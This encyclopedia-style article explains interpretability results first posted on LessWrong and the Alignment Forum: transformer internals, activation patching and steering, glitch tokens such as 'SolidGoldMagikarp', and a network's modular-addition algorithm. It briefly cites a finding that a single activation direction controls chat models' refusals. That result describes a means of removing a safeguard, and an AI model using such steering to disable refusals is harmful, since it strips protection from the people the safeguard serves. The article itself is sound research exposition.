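# Interpretability findings first published as LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts

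## Background: transformers, their internal activations and two research forums

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison fits because nobody writes down the method a network uses. An automatic training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network does its task well, and those weights determine the method.

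Between 2020 and 2024, researchers first published several well-known interpretability results as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, without peer review. Only some of the posts later became conference papers. Most of the results concern transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, ChatGPT and most other language models.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

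A language model takes in some text and produces a score for every piece of text that could come next. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda uses an example that many interpretability researchers have studied: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The natural continuation is "Mary". Even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in several sizes in 2019, gets this right.

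First, a tokenizer, which is a program outside the network, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The example becomes fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. The tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, so "autoregressive" becomes "aut" and "oregressive".

The network then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since otherwise the two occurrences of "John" would start out identical. From here on every position in the sentence has its own running vector, and a stack of layers modifies it, twelve blocks in the smallest model and forty-eight in the largest. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of the two adds its output to what is already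 there. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at one position after block $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}.$$

Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream. Layers take their input from the stream through a linear projection and add their results back, so earlier layers affect later ones through it. The stream itself does no processing. The term is still in use, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) opens its analysis with a formal proposition that the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus all the updates so far.

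An MLP layer acts on the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the vector at the current position.

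Elhage and colleagues show why this movement matters by considering a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding leads straight to the output. This model can use only the current token, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". On the example sentence, it could predict only what usually follows "to". The name "Mary" is the fourth token and the prediction happens at the fourteenth, so attention heads have to move the relevant information between them.

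After the last block the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that has one column for each vocabulary entry (in GPT-2, the embedding table turned on its side). The result is 50,257 scores, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The difference between two logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Nanda puts the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" in the smallest GPT-2 at about 3, so the model gives "Mary" roughly twenty times the probability of "John". To produce longer text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

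The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, change with every input. They include the entries of the residual stream and the outputs of individual neurons. Much of the research described here looks for meaning in directions within the space of activations, because the residual stream has a linear structure. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that interacts with it to match without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect the 300th entry of the vector to mean anything by itself. A direction $d$ may still mean something. Projecting the vector $h$ onto it gives a single number, $h \cdot d$, and if that number tracks some property of the text, researchers say that the model represents the property linearly.

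The stream has limited capacity, though. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Individual neurons also often respond to several unrelated things, a property interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. Sparse autoencoders try to deal with this crowding by rewriting activations as a combination of a few out of many learned directions.

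### Observing a model and intervening on it

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of interpretability, divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. The two kinds of method support claims of very different strength, and many disagreements over the forum results depend on which kind of evidence a post had.

The standard tool for observation is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For the example sentence, a researcher could collect thousands of sentences with the same structure, record the residual stream at the last token of each, and train a probe to predict which of the two names occurs twice. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and uses the sign as its prediction. If it succeeds on sentences outside its training data, the activations contain the information in an easily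 readable form.

Even when a probe finds information in a network's activations, the network may not use it. The information could be a by-product of some other computation. A powerful probe can also compute the answer from simpler information, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe's ability more than the network's. Researchers in natural language processing had met these problems years before the forum posts. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term and the communities around it, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that many early probing methods, without proper experimental design, appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A new method therefore needs to be compared against a baseline, which is a simpler or established method.

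In an intervention, researchers change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average value. A drop in performance suggests that the component matters. If performance doesn't drop, the component may still matter, because other components sometimes compensate. Researchers found such backup heads in the smallest GPT-2 when they studied sentences like the one about John and Mary.

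Activation patching is more selective. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda pairs the original sentence with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the bag, so that the correct answer becomes "John". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence, but at one chosen layer and position replace the activation with the stored one.
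3. Let the rest of the run continue normally, and measure how far the gap between the "Mary" and "John" logits has moved back towards its original value.
4. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

In the early layers, the patch restores the original answer only at the tenth token, the one place where the two sentences differ. From around layers 7 and 8 onward, it works at the final token. The model therefore uses those layers to move the information about who is giving the bag directly from the tenth token to the final one, where it makes its prediction.

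Nanda distinguishes patching from ablation. Patching an original activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the right answer, while removing it from a normal run tests only whether the answer depends on it. Nanda regards sufficiency as much stronger evidence. However, both sentences call for a name, so comparing them cannot show how the model recognises that a name should come next. Patching also locates information without showing what the model does with it. The results are consistent with layers 7 and 8 transferring the fact that a name occurs twice, but also with them transferring the name itself, to be compared later. Because a single pair of prompts is noisy ("John" is the more common name, which favours it by about one logit), Nanda recommends swapping the roles of the two sentences and averaging.

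In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the activations, typically to change what the model writes. If adding a direction associated with anger makes the output angry, that direction can cause angry output. This does not show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because adding a large enough vector may put the network into a state that no normal text would produce.

Readers cannot tell from the name "mechanistic interpretability" what kind of evidence a study offers. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term around 2020 for work on image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that, in its strict technical sense, it refers to causal accounts of how intermediate representations lead from input to output, but that many recent authors apply it to any inspection of a model's internals. They add that it has also come to mean the work of a particular community, which for several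 years published much of its research on forums.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a community blog and discussion forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009. Its official subject is human rationality, meaning habits of thought that lead to true beliefs and good decisions. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, promoting thought about AI was one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives for founding the site.

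Anyone can open an account. Moderators review each new user's first post or comment before it goes live, watch the next few, and then give fuller approval. They look for a clear introduction and some awareness of earlier discussion, and hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard. The guide does not mention any check of data or code.

The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The LessWrong team built it, and Habryka (2018) announced its official opening on 29 October 2018 in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, after two months of public testing. Access is much more restricted than on LessWrong. According to the site's question-and-answer page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the Forum has about 50 to 100 members, mostly from organisations such as DeepMind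 and OpenAI and their collaborators. Members can post without review and can promote other people's work to the Forum. Everyone else can post on LessWrong and wait for a member or administrator to promote the piece, or submit it directly to the Forum. The team made direct submission easier in August 2021, though it may take a few days.

The two sites share a database, and *welcome and faq* explains that anything new on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong. The same post can therefore have two addresses. Readers of both sites vote and comment after publication.

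The Alignment Forum's founders argued that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that a website with immediate publication and ratings from many readers was now more promising. The Forum vetted outside submissions heavily and aimed for a higher standard than LessWrong, but it accepted unfinished work, including any idea a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab. This suited projects that were too small or too unfinished for a conference. Nanda obtained the main results on a network trained to play the board game Othello in about twenty hours over one weekend, and spent much longer on the write-up. Nanda described the text on attribution patching as an account of an incomplete project from an earlier job at Anthropic, tidied up later in a personal capacity. At the time of an early 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research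 on AI risk, Nanda was working independently, between jobs at Anthropic and DeepMind.

The two forums also had a ready audience. The Alignment Forum's developers asked 34 people invited to its test version what they wanted to read. Machine-learning research of the kind that safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind do scored 4.2 out of 5, where 4 meant a post every week or two. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many newcomers to interpretability came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they had come to believe that advanced AI might threaten human survival. These people were probably already reading the two forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe also write that until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops.

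Research databases miss much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka name publication on blogs and forums as one reason. Their Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" returned only isolated works from 2010 to 2022, and 23 publications for 2024.

### The results and their dates

Results can be said to have appeared "first on the forum" only in a loose sense. Nanda's text on attribution patching is also on his own website. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) was formally posted as a link to an online notebook, a document that combines text with runnable code. The Othello post responded to an existing conference paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues, so only the post's reinterpretation of their network was new.

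Several of the posts were followed by papers. Both people who wrote the modular addition post also co-wrote the paper, which was published at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders, and Hoagy Cunningham was first author of the paper that followed, with Sharkey as a co-author. Alexander Turner worked with overlapping groups on a maze-solving network and on activation addition, and both projects led to preprints. Andy Arditi and colleagues published their work on refusal at NeurIPS, another leading conference. A preprint led by János Kramár, with Nanda as a co-author, developed attribution patching further.

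In other cases, different people did the formal follow-up. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* and extended it in a notebook the next year. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a trained method in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Much of the discussion of glitch tokens stayed on the forums where it began. LessWrong's index page *Glitch Tokens* lists fifteen posts, ten of them by Matthew Watkins alone or with a co-author.

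| Result | First post | Authors of the post | Claim | Later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | August 2020 | nostalgebraist | Intermediate activations in GPT-2, decoded like final ones, give sensible guesses at the next token | Belrose and colleagues, preprint, 2023 |
| Modular addition | 15 August 2022 | Nanda and Lieberum | A small transformer learns to add with a Fourier-based algorithm that can be read from its weights | ICLR 2023 |
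| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Sparse autoencoders can separate features that share the same neurons | Cunningham and colleagues, ICLR 2024 |
| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | Jessica Rumbelow and Watkins | Certain tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", cause anomalous output in GPT models | None by the same authors |
| Attribution patching | 2023 | Nanda | Three passes through a model approximate all activation patches at once | Kramár and colleagues, preprint, 2024 |
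| Maze network | March 2023 | Turner and colleagues | Changing a few activations redirects a network that solves mazes | Preprint, 2023 |
| Othello | 29 March 2023 | Nanda | A linear probe can read the board if it distinguishes "mine" from "theirs" instead of black from white | BlackboxNLP workshop, 2023 |
| Activation addition | May 2023 | Turner and colleagues | Adding the difference between activations on two prompts steers GPT-2-XL | Preprint, 2023 |
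| Refusal | April 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | A single direction controls whether chat models refuse requests | NeurIPS 2024 |

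## Glitch tokens: strange behaviour observed in deployed models

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that causes erratic output when it occurs in a prompt. The most famous one is " SolidGoldMagikarp", in which the leading space is part of the token. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), published on LessWrong on 5 February 2023, listed 133 such tokens. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models to repeat one of them, the models usually produced an evasion or an unrelated word, and occasionally an insult. The post became one of the ten highest-scoring in the site's history. Rumbelow and Watkins added measurements on open models a day later in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023).

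### An accidental find among the embeddings

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, then at the AI alignment training programme SERI-MATS, were originally developing a method for finding a prompt likely to produce a target completion. It adjusts the input embeddings in small steps to raise the target's probability, while keeping them close to the embeddings of real tokens. As part of this work, they clustered the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J using k-means, which sorts points into groups around average positions called centroids. GPT-J is an open model with six billion parameters that uses GPT-2's vocabulary.

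Many of the groups had a clear theme. But when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to each group's centroid, they kept finding the same few strings whatever the theme, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They first guessed that these tokens had the shortest vectors, but dropped the idea. They then guessed that the tokens lay close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, which was true for the smallest GPT-2 and for GPT-J. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from that centroid, compared with 1.00 for the average token. In GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, the anomalous tokens were instead among the farthest from the centroid, at about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.8.

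Rumbelow and Watkins found nothing substantial about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". Some people who experimented with GPT-3 already knew of this. Participants in a Twitter thread of 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), shared the token as a curiosity. One participant reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably gave "distribute" while the older text-davinci-002 gave "disperse", which made the token useful for identifying related models. Rumbelow and Watkins's contribution was to find many more such tokens and connect them with positions in embedding space.

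### Evasions, insults and varying answers

ChatGPT offered no settings and changed from day to day, so Rumbelow and Watkins moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They wrote twelve versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?" and set the temperature to 0. Lowering the temperature gives more of the probability to the token with the highest logit, and at 0 the program always picks that token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

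Many completions were evasions such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." Others replaced the string with a different word, sometimes another glitch token that the model would not produce when asked for it directly. The model responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." A few completions were ominous, and some spelled out unrelated words letter by letter. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that the fragment " newcom", an ordinary token, appeared in about 15 per cent of the many thousands of completions they generated.

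The answers also varied at temperature 0. For " guiActiveUn", the model produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. A computer does the model's arithmetic with limited precision, and the results can differ slightly from run to run. This normally makes no difference because one logit is clearly the highest. If a strange input leaves several logits almost tied, a tiny error decides the first word and therefore affects the rest of the text. One commenter reported that OpenAI's models showed the same instability on ordinary prompts, with probabilities shifting by around one percentage point between calls. If so, glitch tokens only made an existing fault easier to see.

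To look for more examples, Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens through a repetition prompt on davinci-instruct-beta. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat the rest in lists of fifty, which left 374 candidates. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The second group is mostly word fragments that rarely stand alone. For example, ChatGPT turned "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "bsite" into "website". New finds soon brought the "truly weird" list to 141. Rumbelow and Watkins called their search "somewhat ad hoc" and their definition fuzzy.

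The best-controlled result in the follow-up post concerns open models. GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins gave them three worked examples of copying a string and then a fourth string to copy. They ran this test on 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
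|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2-XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the more informative comparison because they were also new to the models. A tokenizer breaks them into short, common pieces, and the models copied those pieces well, so unfamiliar text alone is not enough to cause the failure.

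### What readers could reproduce

A commenter on the first post reported reproducing the word substitutions and the answers that broke off early, but not the insults, religious themes or ominous remarks. Some apparent evasions were explained by the token going missing. When the commenter asked ChatGPT what "龍喚士" was and then asked it to repeat the question, it answered "What is?", without the token. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because the commenter's examples came from ChatGPT and the insults in the post came from davinci-instruct-beta.

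Readers of the follow-up asked GPT-3 what a being that used the glitch tokens as its language might think of itself. GPT-3 gave grandiose answers about power and self-copying code. Someone then ran the same prompt without the tokens, and GPT-3 still wrote about "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential", so the prompt itself had produced the theme. Rumbelow and Watkins had no comparable control for the insults, such as a count of how often davinci-instruct-beta insulted people who asked it to repeat ordinary words.

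By 14 February, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT repeated the strings correctly, and Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that OpenAI had patched it. Its behaviour had already changed before then. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first answered "Followers", two weeks later answered "406", and then stopped after the opening quotation mark.

A few saved completions are enough to show that a deployed model trained to follow instructions can fail to repeat a word. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because the authors picked the most striking from thousands. They also cannot establish the cause, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights or embeddings. After the patch, nobody could reproduce the ChatGPT observations, and outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model, the tokenizer or the handling of input. The GPT-2 and GPT-J results can still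 be checked, because anyone can download those models and rerun the test.

### How a token goes untrained

Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a possible, partial explanation: OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text and then trained the models on more carefully selected text, in which some of the tokens hardly occurred. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, later filled in the training side. Put together, the account has five steps:

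1. Developers build the vocabulary with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A string that is common enough in the sample ends up as one token, even if it is somebody's username.
2. The developers then train the model on different or more heavily filtered text, where that string is rare or absent.
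3. Training changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the input. The embedding of an absent token stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a rule that steadily pulls weights towards zero.
4. On the output side, every training step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the correct next one. A token that is never correct only ever gets pushed down.
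5. When a user types the string, the tokenizer turns it into that single token. The model receives a vector that carries almost no information about the letters, and has to continue the text anyway.

The way the tokenizer handles spaces supports this account. Watkins pointed out in the comments that "rawdownload" is a single glitch token when it directly follows a quotation mark. After a space, the tokenizer splits the same letters into " raw" and "download", and ChatGPT repeated them correctly. The letters and the request are the same in both cases, so the token causes the failure.

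Commenters also worked out where many of the strings came from. One found " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" in a GitHub file belonging to a bot that kept a leaderboard for r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of these comments. That is enough for a username to get its own token, but comments that contain only a number are the kind of text that developers filter out before training. The creator of TPPStreamerBot explained in the thread that the bot had copied a streamer's chat messages to Reddit. Other commenters recognised variable names from the game Kerbal Space Program.

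The counting community may also explain why ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", since the token, if it occurred in training, probably appeared among numbers. Because such tokens may have occurred in training, Land and Bartolo prefer the term "under-trained", and call a token "untrained" only when there is clear evidence that it never occurred.

Some glitch tokens are by-products of longer ones. Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces of each merge, so " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary even though it almost always appears as part of " TheNitromeFan". The same thing happens with ordinary words. A forum user who searched an open re-creation of GPT-2's training text found the token " practition" only 13 times, mostly in misspellings, because "practitioner" has its own token.

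### Disputes over the clustering

The clustering that led to the discovery was the hardest part to interpret. One commenter argued that it was an artefact of GPT-2's design. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for its input and its output scores (known as tied embeddings). A rare token's position in that matrix therefore mostly reflects step 4 above, the constant pressure never to output the token, and reveals little about how the model handles it as input. The commenter believed that GPT-3 had separate matrices and expected the clustering not to appear there.

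This is a good argument about GPT-2, but it cannot explain GPT-J, which has separate matrices and still showed the tightest clustering of the three models. Step 3 is a more likely cause in GPT-J. Embeddings that training never touches stay small or shrink, so they collect in one place.

Another commenter was unimpressed and passed on a colleague's view that the effect was ordinary "hubness", in which a few points in a high-dimensional space tend to become the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Music retrieval researchers had seen the same effect when one Joni Mitchell song kept coming up in unrelated searches. Hubness explains why the same tokens appeared next to so many centroids, and Rumbelow and Watkins accepted this when a reader raised it under the follow-up post. It doesn't explain why the models fail to copy these tokens. In GPT-2-XL the anomalous tokens lie far from the centroid,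 and the model still failed to copy half of them.

Two further LessWrong posts that month looked for the reason in the geometry of the output layer. A model scores token $i$ by the product $h \cdot w_i$ of its final activation vector $h$ and the token's output vector $w_i$. Suppose that $w_i$ lies inside the cloud of all the other output vectors. It is then a weighted average of them, $w_i = \sum_j \lambda_j w_j$, with weights $\lambda_j$ that are never negative and add up to 1. It follows that

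$$h \cdot w_i = \sum_j \lambda_j \,(h \cdot w_j) \le \max_j \,(h \cdot w_j).$$

Whatever $h$ is, some other token scores at least as high, so a program that always picks the top-scoring token will practically never pick token $i$. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) reports a test of this, equivalent to running the last step of a GPT model from three million random internal states. The model never produced 510 of the 50,257 tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others from the list of 133. In a control run with random output vectors, every token came up at least 16 times. The effect is clearly real, but it covers only about two thirds of the list, and most of the 510 tokens were not on the list.

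*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens in GPT2* (2023) adds a check that anyone can run on the smallest GPT-2. For some tokens $i$, another token $j$ satisfies $w_i \cdot w_j > w_i \cdot w_i$. The model then outputs token $j$ even if its final vector points exactly along $w_i$. A mechanism like this could produce stable substitutions such as "distribute", but testing it on ChatGPT would have required OpenAI's weights.

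### Land and Bartolo's automatic test

Sander Land and Max Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, turned the anecdote into a procedure that works on any model with public weights. They presented it at EMNLP 2024, one of the main conferences on natural language processing. The procedure first checks the tokenizer for entries that ordinary text can never produce, and sets them aside. It then ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look. For models with separate matrices, the measure is the length of the input embedding, the same quantity that Rumbelow and Watkins had considered and dropped. For models with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused, average their output vectors into a reference $u$, and compute each token's cosine distance from it:

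$$1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}.$$

A small distance means the token's vector points in the same direction as the unused tokens' vectors. This measure doesn't require assuming where the tokens lie relative to the centroid, so the opposite patterns in GPT-2-small and GPT-2-XL don't prevent its use.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2 per cent of the ranking by putting each token into three highly repetitive prompts that would lead a model to output almost any normal token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1 per cent in all three.

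Land and Bartolo could check the ranking against training data for one model, OLMo, whose developers share their token counts. The measures correlated with how often each token had occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. Running the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens instead of the top 2 per cent raised the number of failures only from 175 to 191.

They found under-trained tokens in all 24 open models they tested, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. A selection of their counts:

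| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

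The first four rows are the best evidence for the mismatch explanation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the same dataset they trained it on, and only ten tokens were confirmed. OLMo uses that tokenizer with other training data and has 178. Mismatch can't be the only factor, though, since the two Gemma models share a vocabulary but their counts differ fourfold. For Qwen1.5, more than four fifths of the tested tokens were confirmed, so the 2 per cent cut-off probably excluded many others.

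Land and Bartolo could not run this analysis on closed models, so they took candidate glitch tokens from open models with the same tokenizer. They placed the strings in a list of "passwords" and asked each closed model to reformat the list without changing anything. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o altered many of the strings. GPT-4o, which uses a new tokenizer, failed on new tokens, some of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 failed on some of the candidates, but Claude 3 reproduced the same ones correctly.

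The automatic test measures only whether a model can output a token, so it gives no information about the insults and threats that first attracted readers.

### Glitch tokens in recent models

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews three of the other detection methods that researchers have since proposed. GlitchHunter looks for clusters in embedding space, much as Rumbelow and Watkins had done by accident. GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and intermediate activations, and GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions most uncertain.

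Recent open models still have glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every vocabulary entry of ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classed between 12 and 20 per cent of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. These figures are far higher than Land and Bartolo's because the definition is much broader. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 15 and 29 per cent of the glitch tokens fail only the counting task, which many people would regard as an ordinary weakness of language models. Under this definition, Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, about forty times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, but the two counts are of little use for comparing the models.

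Tang and colleagues also tried a repair that served as a test of whether the glitch tokens themselves cause the failures. They replaced each glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spells exactly the same text, and left the model's weights unchanged. The best sequence for each token, chosen by trial on separate prompts, fixed 85 per cent of the failures on average. Undoing the tokenizer's last merge fixed only about 40 per cent in the three models where they tried it, so the choice of replacement matters a great deal.

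Some developers now look for the problem before training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes building a model with 120 billion parameters, reports counting how often each of the model's 131,072 tokens occurred in the training text. Many never occurred, including the native digits of Indian scripts, as well as tabs and Windows line endings that an earlier clean-up had removed from the code. The developers corrected the text and left the vocabulary unchanged. Others use Land and Bartolo's approach to compare tokenizers. *MUTANT* (2025) reports far fewer glitch tokens when the last tenth of a vocabulary consists of multi-word entries, and *From Where Words Come* (2026) traces 44 per cent of the under-trained tokens it examined in the code model StarCoder2 to variable names and their parts. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), which still uses " SolidGoldMagikarp" as its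 example, says that developers seldom identify these tokens and argues that audits should be standard.

The evidence for the leading closed models is still anecdotal. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their sources are a LessWrong post about OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss, a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, and another LessWrong post.

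## Modular addition: an algorithm read from a trained network's weights

Grokking is when a neural network fits its training data early but only much later, and abruptly, starts to get unseen examples right. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported it, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. It was puzzling because nothing seems to happen for thousands of steps in between, while the training error stays close to zero and the test error stays high.

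Nanda and Lieberum's post of August 2022 explained how a network trained on modular addition did the task after it had grokked. Unlike the people who studied glitch tokens in GPT-3, Nanda and Lieberum had trained the network they studied, so they could read every weight and examine copies saved during training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis on more networks in a longer ICLR paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

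The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

The network is a transformer with a single block of four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Its residual stream is 128 numbers wide. The input is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the network produces 113 logits at the equals sign, one for each possible answer. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes over the whole training set, using the AdamW optimiser with strong weight decay. The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

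### Addition as rotation

Anyone who works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1 is adding modulo 12. The numbers sit on a circle, adding means turning, and a full turn changes nothing, so the remainder comes for free. The trained network does the same on a circle of 113 numbers. It uses several circles at once, and they differ in their frequency $k$, which is how many places apart two consecutive numbers sit. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where

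$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$. This is easy, because there are only 113 inputs and the embedding is a lookup table that can hold any values.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $\alpha$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, then

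$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

The values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$, so the network can store them in its weights. For inputs $a$ and $b$, $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

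4. The network adds up these cosines over all its frequencies. The total is the logit for $c$.

Take $a = 70$, $b = 60$ and $k = 14$. The number 70 sits 76/113 of the way round the circle, with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884. The number 60 sits at 49/113, with cosine −0.914 and sine 0.405. Step 2 gives

$$(-0.468)(-0.914) - (-0.884)(0.405) \approx 0.79$$

for the cosine of the sum and about 0.62 for its sine. These are the coordinates of the point 12/113 of the way round, which is where 17 sits. Step 3 therefore gives the answer 17 a score of 1.

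One circle is not enough, though, because the answer 25 scores 0.998 on it. The network that the researchers studied in most detail uses five frequencies, and a wrong answer that does well on one circle usually does badly on another. With equal weight for each frequency, the scores for 70 + 60 are:

| Candidate answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
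| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
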